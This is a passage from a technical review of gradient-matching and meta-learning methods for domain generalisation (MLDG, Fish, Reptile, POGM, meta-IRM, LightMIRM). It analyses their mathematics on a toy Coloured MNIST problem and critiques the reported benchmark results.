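where I is the identity matrix, H_F is the matrix of second derivatives of F at θ, and the gradient on the right is taken at θ′. For a network with millions of weights, H_F would have trillions of entries. Software avoids building it by computing the product of H_F with the vector directly, but this requires running backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients, through the first gradient calculation.

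Li, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Sequential Learning for Domain Generalization*, timed 3,000 training iterations on PACS using ResNet-18, a standard image network. Training on the pooled data took 11.0 minutes, and MLDG took 49.8 minutes.

A cheaper version treats ∇F(θ) as a constant when differentiating the meta-loss, which removes H_F from the formula. *Source-Directed Trajectory Perturbation at First-Order Cost for Domain Generalization* (2026), a paper on detecting synthetic speech, calls this first-order MLDG. It still promotes agreement between the groups, because it computes G's gradient at θ′ rather than at θ:

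∇G(θ′) ≈ ∇G(θ) − αH_G ∇F(θ).

The gradient of the inner product ∇F·∇G has two parts, H_G∇F and H_F∇G. First-order MLDG keeps one and drops the other. If every environment rotates through the held-out group, the two parts are equal on average, so first-order MLDG encourages the gradients to agree half as strongly as full MLDG does. Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018), in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, derived the same factor of two for MAML and its first-order version.

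### Early results for MLDG

Li and colleagues first tested MLDG on nine artificial two-class problems, whose boundaries each curved differently away from the same diagonal line. A small network trained on eight of them together learned a boundary with a bend in one corner. MLDG and its two variants learned nearly straight boundaries, closer to the shared diagonal.

Li and colleagues trained AlexNet, an older image network, on three of the four PACS styles and tested it on the fourth. Average accuracy was 67.2% for pooled training and 70.0% for MLDG. Setting α to zero, which removes only the inner step, gave 67.9%, so about two of the three points gained came from that step. Applying MLDG only to the final, fully connected layers gave 68.9%. The cosine variant reached 68.4% and the gradient-length variant 67.5%. The paper reports one figure per setting on PACS, with no measure of variation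 between runs, so the smaller differences are weak evidence.

MLDG was also tested on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. In one task, the program had to balance poles of unfamiliar lengths, with a maximum score of 200. A program trained on all the source lengths together averaged 97, one trained on a single random length 134, and MLDG 165. The gradient-length variant averaged 175 but failed every trial of another task, in which a car had to climb a hill. These experiments showed that the method could help with changed appearances or physical conditions. None included a cue that predicted the label well in training but reversed in testing.

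### From MLDG to Fish

In each iteration, MLDG compares one group of environments with another but pools the environments within a group. The 2020 paper by Li and colleagues extends the method to a sequence. The model takes an inner step on one environment and is scored on a second, then takes a step based on both and is scored on a third, and so on. The order changes every iteration. For three environments, the same Taylor expansion produces an inner product for each pair. The exact version took 72.6 minutes in the timing test, even longer than MLDG.

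A shortcut for the exact sequential method takes one ordinary gradient step on each environment in turn, then moves the original parameters part of the way towards where those steps end. It needs no second derivatives, and training took 11.04 minutes, practically the same as pooled training. On VLCS, a benchmark of four photograph collections, the shortcut scored 72.8%, against 73.5% for the exact sequential method, 72.3% for MLDG and 71.2% for pooled training.

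Shi, Seely and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization*, arrived at almost the same procedure a year later, from the opposite direction. They began with the inner product as the goal. Let Gᵢ now stand for the gradient of the loss in environment i, and let Ĝ be the average of Gᵢ·Gⱼ over all pairs of environments. Their objective is to minimise

L(θ) − γĜ(θ),

where L is the ERM loss and γ sets the strength of the second term. Minimising this directly requires second derivatives, so they proposed an approximation called Fish. With S environments, one round goes as follows:

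1. Make a copy θ̃ of the parameters θ.
2. Visit the S environments in random order. At each, draw a minibatch (a small random sample of its data), compute the gradient at the current θ̃, and update θ̃ ← θ̃ − α × gradient.
3. Move the original parameters towards the copy: θ ← θ + ε(θ̃ − θ).

When there are many environments, Shi and colleagues sample a few for each round, typically five. On some large datasets, they start from a model trained with ERM.

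### How Fish avoids second derivatives

In the two-bit problem, Fish starts from zero weights with α = 0.1, and its first step, on the 20% environment, takes the weights to (0.05, 0.06). This changes the gradient in the 10% environment from (−0.5, −0.8) to (−0.426, −0.72). The difference, (0.074, 0.08), is exactly −α times the 10% environment's matrix of second derivatives multiplied by the 20% environment's gradient at the starting point. This product is the missing information, and Fish gets it by evaluating an ordinary gradient at the new weights.

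For two environments in general, write g₁ and g₂ for the gradients at the starting point and H₁ and H₂ for the matrices of second derivatives. After a step on environment 1 and then one on environment 2, the total displacement is

θ − θ̃ ≈ α(g₁ + g₂) − α²H₂g₁.

In the reverse order, the last term is α²H₁g₂. The order is random, so on average the displacement is

α(g₁ + g₂) − (α²/2)(H₂g₁ + H₁g₂),

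and the final bracket is the gradient of g₁·g₂. The first term moves the parameters as ERM would. The second moves them in the direction that increases the inner product. (One line of the published proof has a plus sign before the second term, but the lines around it have the correct minus.)

By Theorem 3.1 of the paper, this holds for any number of environments. If the part that matches ERM is subtracted from Fish's average displacement over random orders and minibatches, the direction of the remainder approaches that of −∇Ĝ as α approaches zero. The final step of each round moves θ against the displacement, so it pushes the inner product up.

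The theorem concerns only the direction of the extra push. The size of the push is proportional to α², while the ERM part is proportional to α, so the small steps that make the approximation accurate also make the push weak. Fish has no separate γ to compensate. Shi and colleagues therefore built a version with an adjustable push strength, but found that changing it made little difference on WILDS, a collection of datasets with real-world shifts. It is therefore unclear how much the inner product contributes to Fish's results there.

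### The same loop with different data: Reptile

Fish takes its loop from Reptile, which Nichol and colleagues designed for few-shot learning. Reptile repeatedly picks a task, takes several gradient steps on it, and moves the original parameters part of the way towards the result. With a single gradient step per task, this would be ordinary training on the average loss. With two or more, the expansion used for Fish applies, except that g₁ and g₂ come from two minibatches of the same task.

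| | Reptile | Fish |
|---|---|---|
| Data for the steps within one round | Several minibatches from one task | One minibatch from each of several environments |
| Inner product it raises | Between minibatches of the same task | Between different environments |
| Use after training | Trains further on a few examples of a new task | Works on a new environment without further training |

Raising the inner product within a task means that learning from a few examples also improves predictions on other examples of that task, as few-shot learning requires. In one of Nichol and colleagues' demonstrations, each task is a sine wave with its own height and horizontal shift. The average of all the waves is zero everywhere, so a model trained on the average loss learns nothing useful. A model trained with Reptile also predicts roughly zero at first, but it closely fits a new wave after 32 gradient steps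 on ten of its points.

The same property is unhelpful when a cue works only within one environment. If colour predicts the label in every minibatch from an environment, a step that uses colour on one minibatch also helps on all the others, so Reptile does not discourage the use of colour.

### Tests of the mechanism

Shi and colleagues tested Fish on two artificial problems in which they controlled every cue. The first is a linear classifier with four binary features and a binary label. In every environment, half of the examples have label 0 and all features off. Another 40% have label 1 and two features on, the first and one that depends on the environment: the second in training environment 1, the third in training environment 2, and the fourth at test. In the remaining 10%, only the first feature is on, and 30% of these examples have label 1. Predicting from the first feature alone is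 therefore 93% accurate in every environment. Predicting from the second and third features together is 97% accurate in training, but both are always off at test.

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Weights on the four features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97% | 57% | 2.8, 3.3, 3.3, 0.0 |
| Inner product optimised directly | 93% | 93% | 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.0 |
| Fish | 93% | 93% | 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.0 |

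Fish gives the most weight to the invariant feature, as intended, but each of the two spurious features still has half as much. The models differ in test accuracy only because they predict different labels when the first feature is on and the other two are off. This input is close to the decision boundary of both models, since the weight on the first feature and the constant term nearly cancel (2.8 and −2.7 for ERM, 0.4 and −0.4 for Fish). The example shows that Fish can shift a model towards the invariant feature, but not that it removes the spurious ones.

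The second problem is to classify images of coloured squares and ovals by shape. Each training environment has its own two colours, one for squares and one for ovals, so colour and shape both predict the label perfectly. At test time, each shape gets a colour drawn at random from all those used in training. The results below are for ten environments.

| Method | Test accuracy with ten environments |
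|---|---|
| Fish | 100% |
| ERM | 50% |
| Reptile | 50% |
| Fish with randomly grouped data | 50% |

There are two shapes, so guessing would score about 50%. The comparison with random grouping isolates the effect of separating the environments, because it keeps Fish's loop and step sizes but fills each minibatch with data from all of them. A step that learns the colours in one minibatch then helps on every other minibatch, so the inner product no longer favours shape. Reptile stayed at 50% however many environments there were. These results suggest that Fish works here by comparing environments, and that taking several steps before each update is not enough.

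Shi and colleagues also tracked the inner product between gradients from different environments during training, normalised by their lengths. With 15 environments, it rose under Fish and stayed flat under ERM. Optimising the inner product directly gave similar accuracy to Fish but took about ten times as long. ERM also solved the problem, with 95% accuracy, once there were 40 or more environments, perhaps because learning the shape had become easier than memorising 80 colours.

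In both problems, however, each spurious cue occurs in only one training environment. An update that fits pink and purple in one environment does not help in another that has only blue and yellow, whereas an update that fits shape helps in both. In Coloured MNIST, by contrast, red predicts the same label in both training environments, and only the strength of the relation varies. At zero weights, colour contributes 0.48 to the inner product of 0.73, more than shape does. Success on the coloured shapes is therefore good evidence that Fish can ignore cues confined to one environment, but weak evidence about cues that all the training environments share.

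Random grouping mattered much less on natural images. Fish beat its randomly grouped version by 2.1 percentage points on OfficeHome and by 1.6 points on PACS, where Fish only equalled ERM. It beat the random version by 0.9 points on a set of satellite images, which is less than the variation between runs, and trailed it by 0.1 points on VLCS.

### Meta-learning a regulariser or the structure of features

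MLDG and Fish use the cross-environment step to train the classifier's own weights, but it can train other things. MetaReg, which Balaji, Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa introduced in 2018, learns a regulariser, a term added to the loss that discourages large weights. It learns how strongly to discourage each weight in the classifier's final layers. *Meta-learning and data augmentation for mass-generalised jet taggers* (2021), a particle-physics paper, describes the procedure, which trains those layers on one environment with the regulariser, measures their loss on another without it, and adjusts the regulariser to reduce that loss. A new model then trains on all the data with the finished regulariser. In the 2020 comparison by Li and colleagues, MetaReg scored 70.4% on VLCS, against 71.2% for pooled training. MASF, from *Domain Generalization via Model-Agnostic Learning of Semantic Features*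 (2019), keeps the inner step but adds two requirements for the updated model's features. The relations between classes should be the same across environments, so photographs of dogs should resemble photographs of horses about as much as drawings of dogs resemble drawings of horses. Examples of the same class should also lie close together, whichever environment they come from. Khoee and colleagues caution that MASF may be hard to apply to problems with many classes. *Exploring Dualistic Meta-Learning to Enhance Domain Generalization in Open Set Scenarios* (2026) splits the data by class as well as by environment, to help a model recognise test images that belong to none of the classes it knows.

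### Problems with Fish's loop

Two papers from 2025 examine what Fish's sequence of steps does in practice. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Direction from Multifarious Choices*, point out that the copy θ̃ ends each round biased towards the environments it visited last. For example, if each visit moves θ̃ halfway to that environment's optimum, then after three visits the first environment's optimum has a weight of 1/8, the second's 1/4, the third's 1/2 and the starting point 1/8. The bias is small early in training, when each visit covers only a little of the distance, but grows as the model converges. Fish's random ordering should even it out over many rounds, but it pulls the parameters towards a different environment each time.

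Wang and colleagues also show that many weightings of the steps raise the inner product, not only the equal weighting used in Fish. Their method, Arith, gives the steps within a round decreasing weights, in the ratio 3 : 2 : 1 for three environments. This is equivalent to averaging the intermediate models instead of using only the last one, and it brings the result closer to the centre of the environments' separate optima. Nichol and colleagues had similarly suggested that Reptile finds a point close to the solutions of all tasks, but they called this argument informal and less reliable than their Taylor expansion.

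The choice of optimiser for the inner steps is a more practical problem. Researchers often use Adam, whose momentum makes each update a running average that by default gives 90% of its weight to earlier gradients and 10% to the new one. A step meant for one environment then contains gradients from all of them, much as in the random-grouping test. On PACS, Wang and colleagues measured 86.1% for Fish without momentum, 85.4% with it, and 85.3% when each step drew data from all environments. Arith without momentum reached 86.5%. The differences are small, but they suggest that some published results for Fish may come from code that hardly compares environments.

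Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching*, measured how closely Fish's updates agree with those from training on each environment alone. At each round, they ran one round of Fish and separately trained on each environment, starting from the same parameters. They computed the angle between Fish's change to the parameters and each environment's own change. On both Coloured MNIST and PACS, these angles fluctuated considerably, and the angles for different environments moved together less closely than under ERM. Do and colleagues saw no significant improvement over ERM by this measure and attribute the fluctuation to visiting the environments one after another.

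This does not necessarily conflict with the rising inner product that Shi and colleagues observed, because the two measurements are different. Shi and colleagues compared the environments' gradients with one another, while Do and colleagues compared each environment with the step that Fish took. The datasets also differ. Gradients could become more similar on average while individual rounds still veer towards one environment or another. The finding by Do and colleagues still matters because Theorem 3.1 describes an average over all orders, whereas a model in training follows only one at a time.

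### Pareto gradient matching and gradient surgery

Do and colleagues' alternative, Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching (POGM), removes the sequence. It trains a separate copy of the model on each environment, all from the same starting point, and records how far each copy moves. Let h̄ be the average of these movements. POGM searches for a weighted mixture h* of the movements that agrees poorly with h̄, to find what the average step neglects, and then moves the parameters by

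h̄ + κ‖h̄‖ · h*/‖h*‖.

The setting κ limits how far the result can depart from the average, so κ = 0 gives ordinary averaging. The method is called Pareto optimal because it looks for a compromise that cannot be improved for one environment without making it worse for another. It needs no second derivatives and does not have to compare every pair of environments.

POGM averaged 71.7% over seven datasets, compared with 69.1% for Fish and 68.7% for ERM. But Do and colleagues chose the settings for this comparison using data from the test environments. They also report results for several versions of POGM with settings chosen using only the training environments. In one version, the average fell from 70.7% to 66.7%, and accuracy on Coloured MNIST fell from 63.8% to 51.0%. They suggest that POGM performs poorly when the training environments resemble one another and the test environment is very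 different. This follows from its design, since it can only combine directions that come from the training environments, and if all of those directions favour colour, every combination will too.

POGM also differs from MLDG and Fish, although all three are called gradient matching. MLDG and Fish push the parameters towards regions where the environments' gradients agree, which is why second derivatives appear in the analysis. POGM takes the gradients at the current parameters as given and chooses a better compromise between them. *Federated Domain Generalization with Data-free On-server Matching Gradient* (2025) uses a similar approach for organisations that cannot share their data. Each organisation trains locally, and a central server combines their updates so that they agree as well as possible.

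Other researchers have added this kind of correction to MLDG itself. *DGS-MLDG* (2026), on recognising synthetic speech, argues that simply adding the gradients from the two groups of environments slows convergence when they conflict. It uses "gradient surgery", which alters the gradients to reduce conflict before combining them, either for the whole network or layer by layer. *Conflict-Aware Meta-Learning for Generalizable Speech Deepfake Detection* adds that conflicts are hard to identify from small random samples, and steadies the correction by averaging over time. Both papers treat a negative inner product as a fault to repair. But in the two-bit problem, the gradients conflict at the ERM solution because the best weight on colour differs between environments, and an invariance method needs that information. Removing the conflict from each step might make training smoother without reducing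 the model's reliance on colour.

### Masks, noise and the search for agreement

Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026), in *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, apply gradient matching to language models that learn to reason from another model's outputs. They collect problems with the same logical structure but different subject matter, such as mathematics, medicine, law and science, and treat each subject as an environment. Their method multiplies the gradient for each parameter by exp(−τV), where V is the variance of that gradient across subjects and τ sets how strongly variance shrinks the gradient. Parameters whose gradients are the same across subjects get full updates, and the others get smaller ones.

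Gradient variance gives a different result from the inner product. At zero weights in the two-bit problem, the gradient for shape is −0.5 in both environments, so its variance is zero. The gradients for colour are −0.6 and −0.8, with a variance of 0.01. With τ = 100, the mask would cut the colour update to 37% of its size and leave the shape update unchanged, even though a gradient step in either environment would increase the colour weight. At first this would only slow the learning of colour, and the mask doesn't specify where training should end.

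Two other methods look for parameters where the environments' gradients agree, without computing second derivatives. *Gradient-Guided Annealing for Domain Generalization* (2025) repeatedly perturbs the parameters early in training to find a point where the gradients align, on the view that the early path affects where the model ends up. *Flatness and Gradient Alignment Are Both Necessary* (2026) adds random noise to the updates and uses the disagreement between gradients to steer the model away from regions where they conflict strongly. It also searches for flat regions, where small changes in the parameters hardly affect the loss, and argues that neither flatness nor gradient alignment is sufficient alone. *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026) raises a separate objection to most work in this area, which is that some parameters learn much faster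 than others and can come to dominate training even when the environments' gradients are well aligned.

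## Meta-IRM, its algorithm and its experiments

MLDG and Fish use the cross-environment step to make gradients agree. In 2021, Bae, Choi and Lee instead used it to solve the two-level IRM problem itself. MAML already has two levels, the trial update and the change to the starting point, and they proposed using these as the two levels of IRM. Unlike IRMv1, their method, meta-IRM, does not assume that the classifier is linear.

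### The algorithm

MLDG splits the environments into two groups and takes one inner step per iteration. Meta-IRM takes a separate inner step on every training environment:

1. For each environment i, make a trial update on that environment's loss, θ′ᵢ = θ − α∇Rᵢ(θ).
2. Compute the meta-loss Mᵢ, which is the loss of θ′ᵢ summed over the other training environments.
3. Compute σ, the standard deviation of the meta-losses M₁, …, Mₘ.
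4. Discard the trial updates and change the original parameters: θ ← θ − β∇(Σᵢ Mᵢ + λσ).

Here α and β are step sizes, and λ is the weight of the standard deviation. Unlike MLDG, meta-IRM leaves the loss of θ itself out of the training objective and uses only the losses of the updated models. At test time, however, it uses θ without any update.

Bae, Choi and Lee describe σ as an auxiliary loss that stabilises training and speeds up convergence. It is close to the V-REx penalty, but uses the standard deviation instead of the variance and applies to the models after their inner steps. The two-bit version of Coloured MNIST suggests that σ does more than stabilise training. The table gives the meta-losses from three starting points, with α = 0.1.

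| Starting point | Step on 20% environment, loss in 10% | Step on 10% environment, loss in 20% | Sum | σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, 0.29 × shape + 0.60 × colour | 0.168 | 0.270 | 0.438 | 0.051 |
| 0.5 × shape | 0.349 | 0.350 | 0.699 | 0.0004 |
| Zero for every image | 0.431 | 0.433 | 0.864 | 0.0007 |

ERM easily scores best on the sum of the meta-losses alone. The starting point with the lowest sum has the same weights as ERM to two decimal places. The shape rule's meta-losses are almost equal, unlike ERM's, so it scores better than ERM once λ exceeds about 5. The null predictor's meta-losses are also almost equal, but their sum is much higher.

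Meta-IRM also uses gradient dropout, which randomly leaves out parts of the gradient in the inner step to add noise and discourage overfitting. Training stops when the validation losses are nearly equal across environments. A model that relies on colour has a lower loss where colour is more reliable, so this rule selects a point in training when the model treats the environments alike. The rule works independently of σ, which also favours equal losses.

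Meta-IRM also has more settings to choose than IRMv1. Kamath and colleagues point out that there is no known principled way to choose IRMv1's penalty weight, and that IRMv1's performance often depends on it. Meta-IRM has its own λ, plus an inner step size and a dropout rate.

### Whether meta-IRM solves the ideal problem

Bae and colleagues say that meta-IRM directly solves the ideal IRM problem. They say the inner step finds the classifier for one environment and the outer update improves the representation. There are several reasons to doubt this.

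IRM requires a single classifier that is optimal in every environment. Meta-IRM's inner steps produce a different model for each environment and do not force these models to agree.

In the two-bit problem, if the representation contains only colour and the inner level finds the best classifier exactly, the best weight on colour is 0.6 in the 20% environment and 0.8 in the 10% environment. Ideal IRM rejects this representation because the weights differ. Using each weight in the other environment gives meta-losses of 0.20 and 0.34, only 0.02 above the lowest loss that colour can reach in each. Their sum is 0.54, compared with 0.75 for shape. So without σ, meta-IRM would select colour over shape even if its inner level were perfect, because a cue that varies between environments raises the meta-loss only slightly instead of violating a constraint, as it does in IRM.

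In practice the inner level is a single gradient step on all the model's weights. Suppose the model starts at the correct answer, the shape rule 0.5 × shape. Rescaling this rule does not lower the loss in either environment, so an inner step restricted to the classifier would leave it unchanged. A step on all the weights, with α = 0.1 and the 20% environment, moves the model away from the correct answer by giving colour a weight of 0.045.

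Taking more inner steps would not fix this. If the inner level minimised the loss over all the weights in the two-bit problem, it would end at 0.35 × shape + 0.49 × colour in one environment and 0.21 × shape + 0.71 × colour in the other, whatever the starting point. The meta-losses would then not depend on θ, so the outer level would have nothing to learn. A neural network has many minima, so its starting point would still have some influence. But the method relies on the inner step being incomplete, so the single step is not just a way to approximate a full inner solution with less computation.

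Bae and colleagues reply that the inner step mostly changes the classifier. They measured how similar each layer was before and after the step, and found that the earlier layers changed little. *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* (2019), a study of why MAML works in few-shot learning, similarly found that MAML mainly reuses the same features for every task. It also found that ANIL, a version that updates only the final layer in the inner loop, performs just as well on standard benchmarks.

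This reply is only partly convincing. Bae and colleagues measured the similarity in a version of meta-IRM without the standard-deviation term, which is not the version that produced their main results. The finding about MAML also does not hold everywhere. *Meta-ticket* (2022) describes BOIL, which does the opposite of ANIL, freezing the final layer in the inner loop so that the features have to change. BOIL outperforms both MAML and ANIL when the test tasks come from a different domain, which is closer to the situation meta-IRM is meant for. And if the earlier layers barely change, Bae and colleagues could have frozen them in the inner step, which would have brought the method closer to IRM with no downside.

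In a later attempt to solve IRM with two levels, *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* (Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives each environment its own classifier on a shared representation. The method, BLOC-IRM, improves each classifier with one gradient step, averages the classifiers into one, and trains the representation to lower the loss of the average. This forces the environments to share a classifier but does not ensure that it is invariant. In a first version, the averaged classifier was hardly ever optimal in the individual environments, so Zhang and colleagues added a penalty on its squared gradient in each environment. The penalty is much like the one in IRMv1 but applies to the whole classifier, and it worked better than the other penalties they tried from earlier methods.

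### Results on Coloured MNIST

The main experiment uses the standard Coloured MNIST. Bae and colleagues report these accuracies on unseen images and give the variation between runs for the reversed setting.

| Method | Colour wrong 10% | Colour wrong 20% | Colour wrong 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 88.6% | 79.7% | 16.4% ± 0.8 |
| IRMv1 | 71.4% | 70.8% | 66.9% ± 2.5 |
| V-REx | 71.5% | 71.1% | 68.6% ± 1.2 |
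| Meta-IRM | 70.9% | 70.8% | 70.4% ± 0.9 |

Meta-IRM is the most accurate method in the reversed-colour setting, and its accuracy varies by only half a point across the three settings, as one would expect from a model that ignores colour. IRMv1's accuracy falls by 4.5 points between the first column and the last, so it still relies on colour a little.

Meta-IRM's lead over the penalty methods is real in this table but small compared with the effect of ordinary training choices. The IRMv1 result is identical to the one Arjovsky and colleagues published in 2019, including the variation between runs. Their code computed each gradient on the full training set. Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with batches of 1,024 images and averaged the accuracy over 19 colour settings. The smaller batches raised IRMv1's accuracy from 67.1% to 68.3% and V-REx's from 67.4% to 68.4%. Across seven methods,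 the gap between the best and the worst shrank from 2.5 points to 1.1. Meta-IRM was not among the seven, so it is unclear how much of its lead would remain with smaller batches.

Small changes to the data can also affect accuracy. In *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Choe, Ham and Park (2020) varied the label noise so that shape was slightly more reliable in one training environment than in the other. IRMv1's test accuracy was 66.2% when the noise was equal and 70.4%, the same as meta-IRM's main result, when it differed by five percentage points. Bae and colleagues report a decline in a similar test. Even the accuracy of a model trained on greyscale images, meant to show what is achievable without colour, varies between papers, from 70.6% in Choe and colleagues' experiments to 73.4% in Zhang and colleagues'.

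### Less data

Meta-IRM has a much larger advantage when data are scarce. Bae and colleagues halved the training data, from 25,000 to 12,500 images per environment.

| Method | Reversed colours, full data | Reversed colours, half the data | Colour wrong 10%, half the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | 66.9% | 58.5% ± 2.5 | 73.2% |
| V-REx | 68.6% | 61.3% ± 1.4 | 75.0% |
| Meta-IRM | 70.4% | 68.3% ± 2.3 | 70.6% |

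With less data, IRMv1 and V-REx became more accurate in the familiar setting, where colour helps, and less accurate in the reversed one, because they had gone back to using colour. Meta-IRM lost only about two points in the reversed setting and hardly changed in the familiar one. Its lead of seven to ten points is too large to attribute to variation between runs, and is the paper's best evidence that meta-IRM does something the IRMv1 and V-REx penalties do not.

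However, this result does not support the claim that meta-IRM solves the ideal problem more exactly. With finite samples, no useful predictor is exactly optimal in several environments at once, so an exact solver should have more trouble as the data shrink. Gradient dropout and early stopping are more plausible explanations, since both commonly limit overfitting. Running IRMv1 and V-REx with the same stopping rule would show how much of the gap is due to early stopping.

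### More classes and punctuated text

Choe and colleagues extended Coloured MNIST to five and ten classes, each with its own colour. Bae and colleagues tested meta-IRM on both versions and took the results for ERM and IRMv1 from the earlier paper rather than rerunning those methods.

| Method | Five classes, training | Five classes, test | Ten classes, training | Ten classes, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
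| ERM | 95.2% | 41.0% ± 0.6 | 92.6% | 39.2% ± 0.9 |
| IRMv1 | 82.2% | 62.0% ± 2.4 | 83.4% | 58.6% ± 2.5 |
| Meta-IRM | 76.4% | 74.0% ± 3.6 | 79.5% | 73.4% ± 3.2 |

Meta-IRM's gains of 12 and 15 points over IRMv1 are impressive, but its five-class result is almost too good. Its average is only one point below the 75% limit set by label noise, and higher than that of a model trained without colour. Ignoring colour cannot explain this advantage, because the comparison model never saw colour. Something else must have helped, most likely Meta-IRM's protection against overfitting again, which matters when a quarter of the labels are wrong. That protection could also explain some of the gain over IRMv1.

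The results also vary widely between runs. With an average of 74.0% and a standard deviation of 3.6 points, either some runs exceeded 75% or a few fell far below the rest. The training accuracies of 76.4% and 79.5% are above 75%, so the models either still relied partly on colour or memorised some of the noisy labels.

The text experiment uses PunctuatedSST-2, another of Choe and colleagues' datasets, in which the model has to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Choe and colleagues removed the final punctuation, then ended most positive sentences with a full stop and most negative ones with an exclamation mark. The punctuation and labels have the same error rates as the colours and labels in Coloured MNIST.

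Choe and colleagues used a simple model that averages the representations of the words in a sentence. ERM reached 30.4% at test and IRMv1 61.4%. The same model trained and tested without the added punctuation reached 61.5%. Bae and colleagues also ran meta-IRM on this dataset, but the test can hardly separate it from IRMv1 because IRMv1 already does as well as the model trained without the cue. The results do show that invariance methods can stop a text model from relying on a planted cue, at least when the cue is a single character and the model ignores word order.

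### The ablations

Bae and colleagues removed or changed one component of meta-IRM at a time and trained on the standard version of Coloured MNIST.

| Version | Colour wrong 10% | Colour wrong 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Full meta-IRM | 70.9% ± 0.9 | 70.4% ± 0.9 |
| Without the standard-deviation term | 73.0% ± 0.8 | 64.2% ± 3.2 |
| First-order gradients | 62.6% ± 5.5 | 59.1% ± 6.3 |
| Inner step and meta-loss on the same environment | 89.3% ± 1.6 | 13.6% ± 6.6 |

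The last row tests whether the meta-loss needs to come from a different environment. Each updated model is scored on the environment it was updated on, which makes the method close to ordinary MAML, and its accuracy is about the same as ERM's. The two-level structure therefore does nothing for invariance by itself. This is the clearest result in the paper, and it agrees with Shi and colleagues' finding that Fish stops working when every batch mixes the environments.

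Removing the standard-deviation term lowers accuracy by 6.2 points in the reversed setting and raises it by 2.1 points where colour is helpful, so the model relies more on colour. This version scores 64.2%, below IRMv1 (66.9%) and V-REx (68.6%). The cross-environment step therefore accounts for most of the improvement over ERM, but Meta-IRM beats the two penalties on the main test only when it combines that step with the standard-deviation term, which is itself close to the V-REx penalty.

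A large inner step may explain how the version without σ reached as much as 64.2%. In the two-bit problem, minimising the sum of the meta-losses leads back to ERM when the inner step is small. At α = 1.2, however, the sum is lowest at about 0.49 × shape + 0.41 × colour, a rule that follows shape whenever the two cues disagree. The inner steps then raise the weight on colour to 0.46 in one environment and 0.64 in the other. Because the updates add colour, the best starting point has less of it, and the method uses the starting point at test. In this problem, the weight on shape exceeds the weight on colour once α is above about 1.16. Something similar could happen in a neural network, though the two-bit problem cannot show at what step size.

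With first-order gradients, which leave out the second derivatives, accuracy falls to 62.6% and 59.1% in the two settings, and the results vary widely between runs. The model seems to have learned less about the digits, since going back to relying on colour would have raised its accuracy in the first setting towards 90%. For MLDG-style objectives, the Taylor expansion predicts that the first-order version only weakens the pressure for gradients to agree. This ablation suggests that meta-IRM also needs the second derivatives to train reliably, so it cannot easily avoid the extra computation they require.

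None of these three versions removes gradient dropout or the stopping rule. Setting α to zero and keeping everything else would test the inner step more directly. The objective would then combine the ordinary losses with their standard deviation, which is V-REx with the standard deviation in place of the variance. Li and colleagues ran the corresponding test for MLDG and found that the inner step accounted for most of the gain.

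### Two spurious features

Bae and colleagues also added a second misleading cue, a patch in the image, while keeping two training environments. They wanted to show that meta-IRM works when there are too many spurious features for IRMv1 to handle.

| Method | Cues wrong 10% | Cues wrong 20% | Cues wrong 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | 93.5% | 86.4% | 13.4% ± 0.3 |
| V-REx | 93.6% | 86.3% | 13.5% ± 0.3 |
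| Meta-IRM | 58.1% ± 3.1 | 56.8% ± 2.9 | 54.5% ± 4.0 |

Meta-IRM is 41 points ahead of the penalty methods in the reversed setting, but guessing between two classes would score 50%. A rule that uses only shape would score 75% in every column. Meta-IRM scores far below that even in the training environments, so reversing the cues is not its main problem. It has avoided colour and the patch but learned little about the digits, so it behaves more like the null predictor than the shape rule.

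The result is also hard to reconcile with the claim that meta-IRM solves the ideal problem. Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that when there are no more training environments than spurious features, a predictor that uses the spurious features can score better on the ideal IRM objective than one that doesn't. If their limit applies here, a method that solved the ideal objective better would find that predictor more reliably and fail at test. Any success beyond the limit must have another cause, such as the standard-deviation term, the stopping rule or incomplete training.

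The limit may not apply to this dataset. A majority vote of shape, colour and patch would score 94.5%, 88% and 14.5% if the patch were as reliable as colour in every environment and its errors were independent of colour's errors. IRMv1 and V-REx come within two points of all three figures, which suggests that colour and patch are equally reliable in each environment and vary together. If so, no weighted sum of the two cues has the same relation to the label in both training environments, and the failure that Rosenfeld and colleagues describe requires such a sum. The target would then be the shape rule, at 75%, which meta-IRM missed by about 20 points. Whether or not the limit applies, this experiment does not show that meta-IRM solved the ideal problem.

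### LightMIRM

The most substantial follow-up is *LightMIRM*, in which Jiang, Wang and colleagues used meta-IRM to predict car loan defaults in China. They had 1.4 million records from a lending company and treated each province as an environment. They trained on loans from 2016 to 2019 and tested on loans from 2020, when the pandemic and changes in the company's business had altered the data.

Meta-IRM was too slow for this purpose. With M environments, it scores each updated model on the M − 1 other environments, so the number of loss and gradient calculations per iteration grows as 2M². LightMIRM scores each updated model on one other environment, chosen at random, and combines this loss with stored losses from recent iterations, giving older ones less weight. This reduces the number of calculations to 4M, and the time for one pass through the data fell from 102 minutes to less than nine.

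The table compares the methods using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, which is higher when a model's scores better separate borrowers who default from those who repay.

| Method | Average over provinces | Worst province |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.578 | 0.389 |
| ERM, then further training on each province | 0.577 | 0.414 |
| V-REx | 0.576 | 0.400 |
| Meta-IRM | 0.578 | 0.407 |
| LightMIRM | 0.579 | 0.418 |

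Meta-IRM slightly improved the result for the worst province without lowering the average, and did a little better than V-REx. Ordinary training followed by separate adjustment for each province did better still on the worst province. LightMIRM had the best result in both columns, but it beat that simple alternative by only 0.004 on the worst province. Jiang and colleagues do not report how much the results vary between runs.

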